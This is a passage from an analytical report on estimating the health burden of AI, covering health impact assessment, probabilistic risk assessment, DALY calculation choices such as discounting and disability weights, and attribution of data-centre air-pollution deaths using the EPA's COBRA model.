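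Subtracting benefits from harms is reasonable when the same people bear the harm and receive the benefit. In the example, the harm falls on children who die of measles and the benefit goes to adults whose melanomas the app finds, but a net figure of four deaths doesn't show this. Where assessors draw the population boundary can make the net figure more misleading. If the developer uses the district's scans to improve the app for patients abroad, counting those patients adds benefits without reducing the harm in the district. Assessors should report harms and benefits separately for each group before giving a net figure.

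Some benefits and harms seem to have no common measure, such as efficient deployment of hospital staff and racial bias. Wagner, Doerr and Schmit argue in *AI Governance* that public health research can help, because discrimination has measurable effects on health. An assessor can count those effects as harms, but this leaves out the wrongs of discrimination that don't affect health.

Assessors also have to decide which systems count as AI. CSET studied incident reports and concluded that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, and that many harms involve single-purpose systems. A definition limited to the largest general-purpose models would therefore exclude the skin cancer app and much of the recorded harm. An analyst who attributed all data centre pollution to AI, however, would overstate AI's contribution. *Health implications of the rapid rise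 of data centers in Virginia* (2026) lists cloud computing and cryptocurrency alongside AI as reasons for the centres' spread.

### Counting each loss once

Suppose a criminal uses a model to write ransomware, the attack shuts down a hospital's computers, and 20 patients die. One analyst files the event under misuse, another under dangerous capabilities and a third under cyberattacks. All three are right, because the labels describe the criminal's intent, the model's ability and the kind of event. But adding up the deaths across the three categories would give 60 instead of 20.

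The remedy is to record the event once and attach the labels to it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* offers labels that would work for this. It describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether the harm is intentional, whether the AI succeeds or fails at its task, and whether people or AI systems cause it. A regulator could then look up all intentional harms or all harms from AI failures, but adding the two lists together could count the same event twice.

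Analysts also need a rule for categorising knock-on effects. In the same paper's example, automation causes mass unemployment, which causes political instability. Deaths in the resulting riots could be counted under labour displacement or under damage to political institutions. An analyst might assign every death to the last AI-related event before it, or to the first. Either rule is somewhat arbitrary, but using both would count the deaths twice.

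Even when entries don't overlap, how finely the list is divided can change the ranking. "AI-assisted cyberattacks" might rank third as one entry, but if it is split into attacks on hospitals, power grids and banks, none of the three might reach the top ten, although the total loss is the same. Assessors should decide how broad each entry should be before they see any estimates.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

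Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how likely a nuclear plant or spacecraft is to fail and how bad the failure would be. In the version for AI by Wisakanto and colleagues, a pathway starts from something about the system, such as a capability, an area of knowledge or access to the internet. It passes through a hazard, a series of intermediate steps and a final vulnerability to the part of society that suffers. The sixth element is the mechanism that carries or amplifies the harm between steps. Assessors estimate each step given the one before and multiply:

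P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if they do)

An HIA draws the same kind of chain, but PRA assessors tend to start from the AI system, while HIA assessors start from determinants of health such as access to care. PRA assessors would ask what happens if the skin cancer app misses melanomas, or if it succeeds at something harmful. They could easily overlook the vaccination clinics, which suffer because of a staffing decision. HIA assessors would be more likely to notice the clinics but less likely to discover that a model can write ransomware, so a list of AI harm pathways needs both approaches.

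The methods differ more in their results. PRA assessors place each outcome in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. The severity bands begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, and most of the likelihood bands are a factor of ten wide. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

The severity bands also have dollar thresholds, which are more consistent than those in the Delphi rubric. At levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, one death corresponds to $10 million. Level 4 pairs 40,000 deaths with $40 billion, or $1 million per death, so the dollar figure appears to be missing a zero. The top level pairs 500 million deaths with $400 trillion, or $800,000 per death, so here too a death counts for less in the worst disasters. The job-loss column also has an apparent misprint, since level 5 starts at 15,000 people out of work for a year, far below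 the 12 million at level 4.

Even with those errors corrected, the risk levels would be too coarse for a burden ranking. A 10% chance of 40,000 deaths has an expected toll of 4,000, and a one in 1,000 chance of 500 million deaths has an expected toll of 500,000, yet both are at risk level 8. The summary reports the highest level in each group of pathways instead of adding the pathways together. This prevents double counting and keeps the worst scenario visible, but it makes a hundred separate pathways that each kill 20 people appear no worse than one of them.

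When a team's estimates still differ after discussion, the procedure also takes the highest, to avoid underestimating risk. This is a reasonable precaution for a developer deciding whether to release a model, but in a ranking it would inflate the PRA pathways relative to pollution or job loss, for which epidemiologists normally give a central estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues defend the broad bands, arguing that exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be falsely precise, and acknowledge that the estimates are subjective and hard to validate. Their framework is most useful here for its pathways and written assumptions, which an analyst can keep while replacing the bands with ranges.

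### What assessors have tried with AI

Williams's 2020 guide adapted an earlier tool for aid-funded health projects. The guide has about two dozen questions, arranged by the parts of a health system, such as workforce, finance, information and governance. They include whether the project will take workers from essential services, who will pay after the pilot ends, and who will own the data. A health ministry that answered them would have a good list of pathways for one project, but no estimate of how large the harms would be.

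The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) gave the assessment more force by making it a condition of access to data. The National Health Service (NHS) in England planned a National Medical Imaging Platform, which would give developers access to scans for training and testing AI. Under the proposal, applicants would first write down possible harms and benefits, and a data access committee would filter the applications. Participants in a workshop would then question the applicants' scenarios and could add their own. The applicants would revise the assessment, and the committee would decide whether to give them the data. The assessment would then be published, and the applicants would update it as the system changed.

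An ordinary HIA is only advisory, but this committee could refuse developers access to the data. It would have no power over developers who trained on scans from elsewhere. The Ada Lovelace Institute described such assessments as largely untested in the public sector, and most of the evidence for their usefulness came from other fields.

Neither proposal seems to have become a model for AI policy. In 2024 Wagner and colleagues knew of no case of anyone deliberately applying a public health lens when developing AI governance. They cited a review of 638 voluntary AI frameworks that identified 78 themes, none focused on public health.

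More recent assessments have focused on data centres. The Virginia paper examines the world's largest cluster and is, to its authors' knowledge, the first assessment of its kind. It argues that better planning could prevent at least some of the harm. HEI Energy's *Data Centers and Health* describes the Pennsylvania pilot, which tests a September 2025 framework for adding up harmful and beneficial exposures. The work began with on-site power sources, including their air emissions and noise. Data centres suit HIA because they have fixed locations and nearby residents, much like the projects HIA assessors already know. Nobody appears to have published a full HIA of a general-purpose chatbot.

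### Criticisms of health impact assessment

Critics complain that few HIAs quantify the effects they predict. WHO replies that qualitative and quantitative evidence are both valuable, and that the public's views deserve the same weight as scientific data. Calculating deaths is also of little use when nobody has measured the dose-response relationship. These are fair arguments for using HIA to advise on a single proposal, where knowing that nurses will leave the vaccination clinics may be enough to change the plan, but they don't help a regulator who has to rank that harm against fraud.

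A second complaint is that assessors rarely go back to check their predictions. WHO says that larger proposals "sometimes" include long-term monitoring of health, which could show whether the predictions were accurate. Winkler and colleagues reply that monitoring should be proportionate, and that assessors can often follow determinants using existing data. In the example, the district could count vaccinations every month without waiting for measles deaths. Checking is also difficult in principle, because if the district follows the assessors' advice and keeps its nurses in the clinics, nobody can tell whether the ten predicted deaths would have happened.

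The sponsor's influence is a more serious problem for AI. Under some guidance, the proponent of a project writes the terms of reference, so a developer could limit the scope to diagnostic errors and leave out staffing. A steering group that includes the affected community can object to a narrow scope. Winkler and colleagues also recommend independent review of large assessments, but they found relatively little HIA expertise worldwide in 2020, and many authorities lacked the knowledge to review an assessment critically. Outsiders may also be unable to test an AI system or see its usage data without the developer's permission.

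*Linking Health Impact Assessment's past best practice with an AI future*, a session proposed for an International Association for Impact Assessment conference, suggests that communities use AI to search HIAs for gaps and inconsistencies, because developers have a near monopoly on technical experts. This could expose a missing pathway in a published report, but it wouldn't give residents the developer's data.

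## Convert deaths and illness into disability-adjusted life years

In the invented example of the skin cancer app, ten children died of measles and six cancer patients were saved, a net loss of four lives. That subtraction treats a death at age one and a death at 65 as equal losses. Suppose each child would have lived another 84 years and each patient gains 22. The app then loses 10 × 84 = 840 years of life and saves 6 × 22 = 132, so it loses over six times as many years as it saves. It would therefore rank well higher by years lost than by deaths. The DALY converts deaths into years in this way and does the same for illness, and each step involves a choice that can change a pathway's rank.

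### Years of life lost

When people die at different ages, an analyst works out the YLL for each age and adds them up:

YLL = sum over all ages of (deaths at that age × remaining life expectancy at that age)

The remaining years come from a life table, which shows how much longer people of a given age can expect to live. Turner and colleagues warn against subtracting the age at death from life expectancy at birth. If life expectancy at birth is 80, someone who dies at 85 would be counted as losing minus five years.

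For each age, the GBD's worldwide reference table uses the longest remaining life expectancy recorded in any country, and since GBD 2010 the figure has been the same for men and women. Economic evaluations often use a local table instead, because a clinic in a poor country can't raise its patients' life expectancy to the highest in the world.

The choice of life table affects what an AI estimate means. Suppose the reference table gives a 70-year-old 18 more years, but 70-year-olds near a data centre live another 12 on average. Someone killed at 70 by the data centre's pollution would probably have lived about 12 more years without it, but the GBD method records a loss of 18 because it compares the age at death with an ideal lifespan. A ranking can use either table, as long as it uses the same one for every pathway.

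### Discounting and age weights

Before GBD 2010, the study also adjusted each lost year for how far in the future it lay and how old the person would have been. Discounting makes future years count for less. At the usual rate of 3%, a healthy year gained ten years from now counts 26% less than one gained today, according to *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment*. Age weighting made years in early and middle adulthood count for more than years in childhood or old age. *Economic Costs Associated with Motorbike Accidents in Kathmandu, Nepal* gives the full formula, which Christopher Murray, one of the DALY's developers, set out in the 1990s. With *s* standing for r + β, it simplifies to:

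YLL = (K·C·e^(−βa) / s²) × [1 + sa − e^(−sL) × (1 + sa + sL)] + (1 − K) × (1 − e^(−rL)) / r

Here *a* is the age at death, *L* the remaining life expectancy and *r* the discount rate, normally 0.03. The constants *β* = 0.04 and *C* = 0.1658 set the shape and scale of the age weights, and *K* is 1 to apply those weights or 0 to omit them. For illness, *a* is the age at onset and *L* the duration, and the analyst multiplies the whole expression by the disability weight.

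The long first term sums the discounted age weights over all the lost years. A year lived at age *x* has the weight C·x·e^(−βx), which peaks at age 25, when a year counts as 1.52 years, compared with 0.68 at age 5 and 0.71 at age 70. Without age weights, the formula simplifies to (1 − e^(−rL)) / r.

For an illustrative death at age 25, assume 60 years of remaining life. Without adjustments, the loss is 60 YLL. With a 3% discount rate it is:

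(1 − e^(−0.03 × 60)) / 0.03 = 27.8 YLL

Discounting therefore removes more than half of the loss. The last of the 60 years counts about a sixth as much as a year lived now. The next table adds a death at 70, with an assumed 18 years remaining.

| Method | Death at 25 | Death at 70 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustments (GBD since 2010) | 60 | 18 | 3.3 |
| 3% discount rate | 27.8 | 13.9 | 2.0 |
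| 3% discount rate and age weights (GBD in the 1990s) | 32.9 | 8.0 | 4.1 |

These differences matter when one AI pathway mostly kills young people and another mostly kills old people. If 100 people die by suicide at 25 and 250 die of heart disease at 70, the suicides account for more lost years without adjustments (6,000 against 4,500). With discounting alone, heart disease accounts for more (about 3,480 against 2,780). An analyst who takes one pathway's burden from a 1990s study and another's from a recent study could rank them wrongly for this reason alone.

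Both adjustments were controversial. *Systematic review of general burden of disease studies using disability-adjusted life years* reports objections that the age weights had no empirical foundation and did not reflect actual social values. Discounting has a stronger defence, at least in cost-effectiveness analysis. If planners discount costs but not health, a programme looks like better value every time they postpone it, because its discounted cost falls while its benefit stays the same. Some economists think this paradox has little practical importance. In its 2021 guidance, WHO asks for results with health discounted at 3% and at zero.

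A ranking of harms has no costs to discount, so the paradox gives no reason to discount the losses. Undiscounted DALYs are also easier to compare with GBD estimates. The choice of discount rate matters even more for losses spread over many generations, such as those from an extinction.

### Years lived with disability

Analysts can count YLD in two ways, by new cases or by existing ones:

YLD by incidence = new cases × average duration in years × disability weight

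YLD by prevalence = people ill during the year × disability weight

For an illness that lasts less than a year, the prevalence version also multiplies by days ill divided by 365. The GBD and WHO switched to the prevalence version with GBD 2010.

The incidence and prevalence methods give similar totals for an old disease with a stable number of cases, but not for a new harm. Suppose a technology makes 1,000 people ill at the start of every year, each for ten years, with a condition of disability weight 0.2. By incidence, the burden is 1,000 × 10 × 0.2 = 2,000 YLD every year from the first. By prevalence, it is 200 YLD in the first year and 600 in the third, and it reaches 2,000 only in the tenth. A prevalence estimate made in the third year would therefore be less than a third of the loss that each year's new patients will eventually suffer.

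The GBD counts all the years lost to a death in the year of death, but it counts years of disability as people live through them. A person killed at 25 adds 60 years to this year's total, while someone who will spend the next 60 years in a condition of weight 0.5 adds half a year. For older conditions, the total also includes people who fell ill in earlier decades, but a harm from a recent chatbot has no such cases. Counting by incidence is therefore fairer when a ranking compares new AI harms that kill with new ones that disable.

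Many people have more than one condition, and adding the conditions' weights could push the total above 1, which would rate illness as worse than death. Hay and colleagues therefore combine weights by multiplication. Weights of 0.4 and 0.2 combine to 1 − (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.52, not 0.6. This matters for psychological harms because depression and anxiety often occur together.

### How researchers measure disability weights

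Researchers estimate disability weights by asking people to compare health states, because no instrument can measure a weight in a patient. *A systematic literature review of disability weights measurement studies* (Charalampous, Polinder and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers asked ten health professionals about 483 states for the 1996 GBD. The panel saw labels such as "dislocation of shoulder: long term, with or without treatment", with no description of symptoms.

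The key method was the person trade-off. In one version, panel members compared extending the lives of some healthy people with extending the lives of a larger number who had a disabling condition. Suppose a member considered one more year for 1,000 healthy people equal to one more year for 2,000 people with the condition. Each year with the condition then counted as half a healthy year, so the condition's disability weight was 1 − 1,000/2,000 = 0.5. The panel did this for a small set of conditions and placed the rest by comparing them with that set.

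Critics objected to the questions and to letting ten experts answer for the whole world. For GBD 2010, researchers instead surveyed 30,230 people in 167 countries, through household surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States and an open website. Respondents read short descriptions of two people, without the names of their diseases, and said which person was healthier. The more the respondents agree, the further apart the two health states are in severity. A statistical model called a probit regression converts the level of agreement into a distance between the states.

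The web survey included population health equivalence questions to set the scale, because distances between illnesses don't show how far any of them is from death. Respondents compared two health programmes and chose the one that had produced more health overall. One prevented 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills rapidly, and the other prevented between 1,500 and 10,000 people from getting a lifelong but non-fatal illness. If respondents split evenly at 5,000 cases, one death equals five cases of the non-fatal illness, and that illness's weight is 1,000/5,000 = 0.2.

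*Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) repeated the web survey in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. The comparisons between illnesses worked well. Correlations between pairs of countries ranged from 0.86 to 0.94, and people who compared the same two illnesses twice gave the same answer about three times in four.

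The comparisons with death worked badly. Raising the number of prevented illnesses from 1,500 to 10,000 should have persuaded many more people to choose that programme, but it raised the probability of choosing it by only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents and 19 among the most educated. The researchers did not use these answers and fitted their results to the GBD 2010 scale instead. That scale also has a weakness, because only GBD 2010's web respondents answered the questions about death, and 93% of them had tertiary education.

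The GBD later combined the two surveys, so the order of its weights is now based on responses from more than 60,000 people. There is much weaker evidence for how many cases of depression equal one death, which an analyst needs to know to rank a chatbot harm against a pollution harm.

### Weights for AI pathways

The next table lists weights for conditions that AI pathways are likely to involve. *Estimating the effectiveness of a hospital's interventions in India* (Chatterjee and Gosselin, 2015) gives the GBD 2010 weights for asthma and injuries. The mental health weights are approximate because GBD rounds since 2010 differ slightly. For a published estimate, analysts should take the exact weights from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which runs the GBD.

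| Condition | Disability weight |
|---|---|
| Depression: mild, moderate, severe | about 0.15, 0.40, 0.66 |
| Anxiety: mild, moderate, severe | about 0.03, 0.14, 0.52 |
| Psychosis (acute schizophrenia) | about 0.77 |
| Asthma | 0.132 |
| Head injury | 0.224 |
| Broken thigh bone, treated | 0.072 |

If 10,000 people each have asthma symptoms for a week, the burden is 10,000 × 0.132 × 7/365 = 25 YLD, less than half the loss from one death at age 25. If the same number have moderate depression for six months, the burden is about 2,000 YLD. The disability weight for severe anxiety is about 17 times that for mild anxiety, so a survey that reports only how many chatbot users feel anxious can't support a YLD estimate.

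The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Chatterjee and Gosselin calculated the DALYs averted by treating 3,445 inpatients at one Indian hospital, using both the 1990 and the 2010 weights. The total for surgery fell modestly, from 11,517 to 9,401, but individual procedures changed much more. Cataract operations fell from 2,599 DALYs to 156, while planned caesareans rose from 593 to 2,957, reversing their order. The method exaggerates the effect of the weights for some fatal conditions because it multiplies even the years saved from death by a disability weight. The two lists of conditions also didn't match exactly, and the closest 2010 category for cataract was moderate vision impairment.

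Weights vary even more across other studies. *Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014) compared 22 studies and found weights for severe depression as low as 0.147, in Estonia. A Dutch panel gave it 0.76, or 0.83 with psychotic features. Suppose a chatbot leaves 100,000 people severely depressed for six months, while a pollutant kills 1,000 people who each had 18 years left. The pollutant causes 18,000 YLL. The depression causes 7,350 YLD with the Estonian weight and 38,000 with the Dutch one, so which harm ranks as more severe depends on the weight used.

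### Does the DALY devalue disabled people's lives?

In 1997 the economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson argued that using DALYs to divide up health resources would be inequitable. Two years later, Trude Arnesen and Erik Nord objected that the person trade-off was based on the assumption that disabled people's lives were worth less. In that exercise, the panel had compared extending healthy people's lives with extending disabled people's lives.

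Defenders reply that a disability weight measures a loss of health, not the worth of a person. The survey questions used since GBD 2010 support this reply better than earlier ones did, because respondents judge which of two people is healthier, not whose life matters more. Someone can accept that paralysis is a loss of health and still believe that a paralysed person has an equal claim to be rescued.

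The reply works for measuring burden but less well for choosing whom to save. In a burden calculation, a 25-year-old wheelchair user and a 25-year-old athlete who die in the same crash each lose 60 YLL, because the reference table ignores disability. Now suppose a planner is calculating how many DALYs a safety rule would avert by saving one of them, and either would live another 40 years. Saving the athlete averts 40 DALYs. Saving the wheelchair user also averts 40 YLL but adds 40 years of disability, which at an assumed weight of 0.3 come to 12 YLD, so the net is 28 DALYs. The planner would therefore prefer to save the athlete, whatever the survey respondents meant by their answers. A ranking of AI harms can avoid this result by counting every death at full YLL and never subtracting for disabilities the victims already had.

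Another dispute is over who should judge how bad a condition is. Patients often rate their own condition as less bad than the public does, partly because they adapt to it, although some researchers dispute this finding. *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort* (Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues, 2016) bases its injury weights on the reports of 29,770 injured people, which avoids asking healthy people to imagine an injury. However, if patients adapt to a permanent loss, weights based on their reports will make the harm look smaller, which could benefit a company that caused the injuries.

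### Do weights hold everywhere?

The main evidence for using one set of weights worldwide is the GBD's 2010 survey. Results from each household sample correlated with the pooled results at 0.9 or higher, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. The GBD team concluded that judgements about health do not vary widely between cultures.

*Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues, 2016) tested this in Lavender Hill, a poor suburb of Cape Town. Interviewers asked 677 people about 51 health states, using the GBD's software and descriptions. The GBD's weights explained only 44% of the variation in the local weights. An untreated forearm fracture had a weight of 0.488 in Lavender Hill and 0.043 in the GBD. Residents seemed to value physical mobility more than mental functioning, which makes sense where people depend on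 manual work, though the interviewers didn't ask them why.

Some answers suggest confusion more than different values. Moderate vision impairment ranked as worse than blindness, and losing one arm as worse than losing both. Severe intellectual disability had the lowest weight, 0.040, far below the 0.304 for a borderline disability. A treated spinal injury at the neck had a weight of 0.306 from the comparisons but 0.700 when residents said how many years of life they would give up to avoid it. Neethling and colleagues concluded that researchers need local weights and less demanding questions. Their survey casts doubt on universal weights but doesn't provide a reliable replacement.

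The consequences of a health condition would vary by place even if people everywhere agreed about its description. An amputation limits a person less where prostheses are available, and blindness may be a heavier burden in a poor country. Charalampous and colleagues found single-country studies of disability weights from only 12 countries, so most countries have no local set. For an AI harm spread across many countries, it is sensible to use the GBD weights for the main estimate and then check whether other published weights change the order of pathways.

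### Health without welfare

The GBD originally described disease burden as a loss of wellbeing. Since 2010 it has counted only departures from full health, and some weights have fallen sharply. The weight for blindness from cataract was 0.600 in the 1990 set, while the weight for blindness was 0.195 in the 2010 set. The weight for infertility fell from 0.180 to 0.011. Someone who badly wants children may find infertility devastating, but many respondents would still call that person healthy.

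The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that health has too many dimensions for a single quantity to capture, so a disability weight must express a judgement about the value of health. Respondents asked whether a deaf person or someone with asthma is healthier have to decide how much hearing matters relative to breathing, because the definition of "healthier" doesn't include a way to compare them.

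Defenders can point out that the narrower question produced strong agreement between countries, which a measure of global burden needs. According to Turner and colleagues, critics reply that people may agree only because the question is so narrow, and might disagree about welfare. Both sides could be right. For AI harms, the narrow definition excludes much of what people complain about. A worker who loses a career to automation and is miserable but not ill adds nothing to the DALY total. Wellbeing measures such as the WELLBY are designed to include that kind of loss.

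### Who bears the loss

A DALY total doesn't show how health losses are distributed across people, and critics think a measure used for policy should give more weight to people who are already badly off.

The GBD's worldwide life table partly addresses this complaint, since a death at a given age counts the same in poor countries as in rich ones. The GBD also reports results by age, sex and place, including 660 areas within countries, but these breakdowns don't show whether the people near a data centre were poor or had already lived with a refinery for 30 years. Analysts can add this information with distributional cost-effectiveness analysis, which tracks gains and losses by social group and can give more weight to the worst off. The extra weight is an ethical choice, so a ranking should also show the unweighted DALYs for each group.

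### How QALYs differ

A QALY is a year of life multiplied by a quality weight, which is 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 are 7 QALYs. The disability weights in DALYs run the other way, with 0 for full health and 1 for death. *Measuring the Burden of Neglected Tropical Diseases* describes the calculations for QALYs gained and DALYs averted as virtually identical. But the two kinds of weight come from different questions, so an analyst can't reliably subtract one from 1 to get the other. A Belgian comparison found that they rise and fall together, though not linearly.

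QALY weights reflect how much people want to avoid a state of health. In the standard gamble, respondents choose between living in that state and taking a treatment that might cure or kill them. In the time trade-off, they say how many years of life they would give up for full health. In most studies, patients describe different aspects of their health on a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D, and researchers convert the answers into a weight using the preferences of a national population. A QALY weight can be negative for a state that people consider worse than death, whereas a disability weight cannot exceed 1.

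The two measures also value death differently. YLL counts every lost year as a year of perfect health, while QALY analysts can allow for the ordinary illnesses of later life. In one English study, newborn boys had a life expectancy of 79.67 years but 68.21 expected QALYs, and newborn girls had 83.33 years but 68.24 QALYs. A death therefore usually adds more DALYs than it removes QALYs. If an analyst counted some pathways in DALYs and others in QALYs, the ranking would favour those counted in DALYs.

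DALYs suit a worldwide ranking better than QALYs because their weights and life table are the same everywhere. QALYs are useful within one country, for example when a trial of a therapy chatbot has already given its participants the EQ-5D questionnaire. QALYs can also reflect effects on daily life that the GBD weights now exclude.

### GBD 2023 as a yardstick

Hay and colleagues estimate that the 375 diseases and injuries in GBD 2023 caused 2.80 billion DALYs that year, or roughly a third of a healthy year lost per person. The rows in this table overlap, so adding them together would count some of the burden twice.

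| Cause or risk | DALYs in 2023 | 95% uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 2.80 billion | 2.57–3.08 billion |
| Non-communicable diseases | 1.80 billion | 1.63–2.03 billion |
| Infections, maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions | 681 million | 642–736 million |
| Injuries | 316 million | 280–356 million |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 193 million | 176–209 million |
| Diabetes | 90.2 million | 75.2–107 million |
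| All 88 risk factors together | 1.27 billion | 1.18–1.38 billion |

The hypothetical disaster that kills a million people would cause 40 million DALYs, less than half the number that diabetes causes every year. A pathway that caused 100,000 DALYs a year would account for about 0.004% of the global total.

For each estimate, the GBD team draws 250 values from the range of plausible results, reports their mean, and discards the lowest and highest 2.5% to get the interval. The interval for all causes is 510 million DALYs wide, more than the total burden of injuries. Trends in mental health are especially uncertain. The age-adjusted rate of DALYs from anxiety disorders rose by 62.8% between 2010 and 2023, with an interval from 34.0% to 107.5%.

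These intervals cover uncertainty in the data and models, but not disagreement about whether to discount or what a weight should measure. For most risk factors, they also include unexplained differences between studies. The team left these differences out for tobacco because of concerns about how policymakers would interpret the very wide intervals that resulted. An AI harm whose interval includes such differences would look less certain than tobacco partly because of that decision.

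An AI harm of 100,000 DALYs would be too small to detect in the global totals, whose margin of error is thousands of times larger. Analysts have to estimate the harm directly, starting with how many people an AI system exposes and how much that exposure raises their risk.

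## Attribute health loss to AI, worked on data centre air pollution

The GBD uses comparative risk assessment to attribute part of the world's heart disease and strokes to polluted air. The same method works for an AI pathway if researchers know how many people it exposes and how much the exposure raises their risk. They know more about both for data centre air pollution than for any other AI pathway.

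### From exposure to attributable DALYs

Brauer, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden and strength of evidence for 88 risk factors*, set out the procedure. Analysts first pool trials and cohort studies to estimate the relative risk (RR), which is the risk of a disease among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. They then estimate how much exposure the population has, and choose a reference level, which in the GBD is the exposure that does least harm to health. These quantities give the population attributable fraction (PAF), the share of the disease that would not occur if everybody's exposure were at the reference level. For an exposure that people either have or don't have, with p as the proportion who have it:

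PAF = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

The formula comes from counting cases. If an unexposed person's risk is r, an exposed person's is r × RR, and the average across the population is r × (1 + p(RR − 1)). Without the exposure, the average would be r, so the excess is r × p(RR − 1). Dividing the excess by the average cancels r and gives the formula.

In an illustrative region with invented figures, 20% of people have an exposure that raises their risk of heart disease by a quarter:

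PAF = (0.2 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.05 / 1.05 = 4.8%

Multiplied by the 10,000 DALYs that heart disease costs the region each year, this fraction gives about 476 attributable DALYs.

Brauer and colleagues also correct for risks that act through other risks. A diet low in fruit can raise blood pressure, which causes heart disease, so adding the burdens of diet and high blood pressure together would count some deaths twice. Particulate matter was the leading risk factor in 2021, with 8.0% of the world's DALYs. That figure already includes deaths from power plants that supply data centres, so adding a separate burden for data centres would count those deaths twice.

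The GBD uses its reference level to estimate how much disease the world could in principle have avoided. *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment* (Forouzanfar, Afshin and colleagues, 2016) lists other possible levels, such as the lowest exposure that would be feasible or cost-effective to reach. A ranking of AI harms needs to compare the air people breathe with the air they would breathe if AI used no electricity. Comparing the air near a data centre with the cleanest possible air would also attribute harm from traffic and wood stoves to the data centre.

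### Why AI is not among the GBD's 88 risk factors

The GBD's 88 entries include groups of risks, such as air pollution, and a total for all risks. They are based on 631 pairs of a risk and a health outcome, such as smoking and lung cancer. A new pair qualifies if the 95% uncertainty interval for its relative risk excludes 1, the value for no effect. This test is fairly lenient because the interval doesn't account for unexplained differences between studies.

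For 211 pairs, Brauer and colleagues added a stricter rating. They widened the interval to include those differences and took a value near the end closest to no effect. The size of the effect at that cautious value determines the number of stars. For harmful exposures, the thresholds are:

| Stars | Increase in risk on the cautious estimate | Number of pairs with this rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 52 |
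| 2 | up to 15% | 79 |
| 3 | over 15%, up to 50% | 55 |
| 4 | over 50%, up to 85% | 13 |
| 5 | over 85% | 12 |

In an invented example, several studies find that warehouse workers have 1.3 times the usual risk of back injury when an AI system sets their pace. If the ordinary interval runs from 1.05 to 1.6, the pairing of AI-set pace with back injury could enter the GBD. If the studies disagree so much that the wider interval runs from 0.9 to 1.9, the pairing gets one star.

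The stars combine the size of an effect with the certainty of the evidence, so a small effect found in every study may get only two stars. That makes them a poor guide to burden, since a two-star risk with a billion people exposed can cause more DALYs than a five-star risk that affects a few thousand. Many AI harms probably have small effects on many people.

AI doesn't fit well in the GBD's list of risk factors, which covers behavioural, environmental and occupational, and metabolic risks. Forouzanfar and colleagues wrote that the study had not quantified other classes of risk, and they treated social, cultural and economic factors as more distant causes. Much of AI's effect on health would come through such factors. Parikh and colleagues also found that there is no agreed measure of exposure to AI, and without one nobody can estimate a relative risk. The size of AI's burden therefore can't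 be inferred from its absence from the list. Particulate matter has the exposure data and cohort studies that AI lacks, and Brauer and colleagues count it among the risks with both a large burden and compelling evidence.

### From a power plant to a death

Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, used COBRA, a screening model from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), to estimate the deaths and illness that US data centres cause. They assigned data centres a share of the pollution from each grid region's power plants equal to their share of the region's electricity use. They also counted backup diesel generators, which they assumed emit 10% of what their permits allow. The national totals exclude chip factories and the rest of the supply chain.

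COBRA uses a simplified table of how emissions in one place affect the air in another to estimate the change in fine particulate matter (PM2.5) and ozone in each county. It then estimates the resulting change in deaths, heart attacks and asthma symptoms, and gives each outcome a dollar value.

The conversion to deaths relies on a dose-response function. In COBRA, each extra microgram of PM2.5 per cubic metre of air multiplies the death rate by the same factor, so the relative risk is e^(β × ΔPM), where ΔPM is the change in concentration and β sets how steep the response is. Everyone in a county breathes the air, so p is 1 and the attributable fraction simplifies to 1 − 1/RR:

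deaths from the pollution = all deaths × (1 − e^(−β × ΔPM))

COBRA has a low and a high value of β, 0.00639 and 0.01133. They correspond to about 6.6% and 12% more deaths for every 10 micrograms. For an illustrative population with 10,000 deaths a year, which is roughly what a little over a million Americans would have, an increase of 0.1 micrograms gives:

- low: 10,000 × (1 − e^(−0.000639)) = 6.4 deaths
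- high: 10,000 × (1 − e^(−0.001133)) = 11.3 deaths

Six extra deaths among 10,000 are too few to detect in death statistics, so the estimate depends on the assumption that a risk measured at larger differences in exposure also holds for a tenth of a microgram. The EPA treats PM2.5 as having no safe threshold, and studies have found harm below the US limit of 9 micrograms. If added PM2.5 does less harm in very clean air, COBRA overestimates deaths in the cleanest counties.

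Han and colleagues' national estimates are:

| Year and scenario | Electricity (TWh) | Deaths (low to high) | Health cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 | 433 (320–546) | $6.7 billion |
| 2028, low growth | 325 | 705 (529–880) | $11.7 billion |
| 2028, high growth | 580 | 1,262 (947–1,576) | $20.9 billion |

The high-growth scenario also includes about 600,000 asthma symptom cases. Power plants account for 1,165 of the roughly 1,300 deaths, and diesel generators for the rest.

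The ranges in the table reflect COBRA's low and high dose-response functions, and don't cover uncertainty about how much electricity data centres will use. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) forecasts 464 TWh for 2028, 80% of the high-growth figure. Deaths in the model rise roughly in proportion to electricity use, so this forecast would mean about 1,000 deaths instead of 1,300. COBRA's projected emissions include the effects of only those regulations in force by May 2018, so power plants in 2028 could be cleaner or dirtier than the model assumes.

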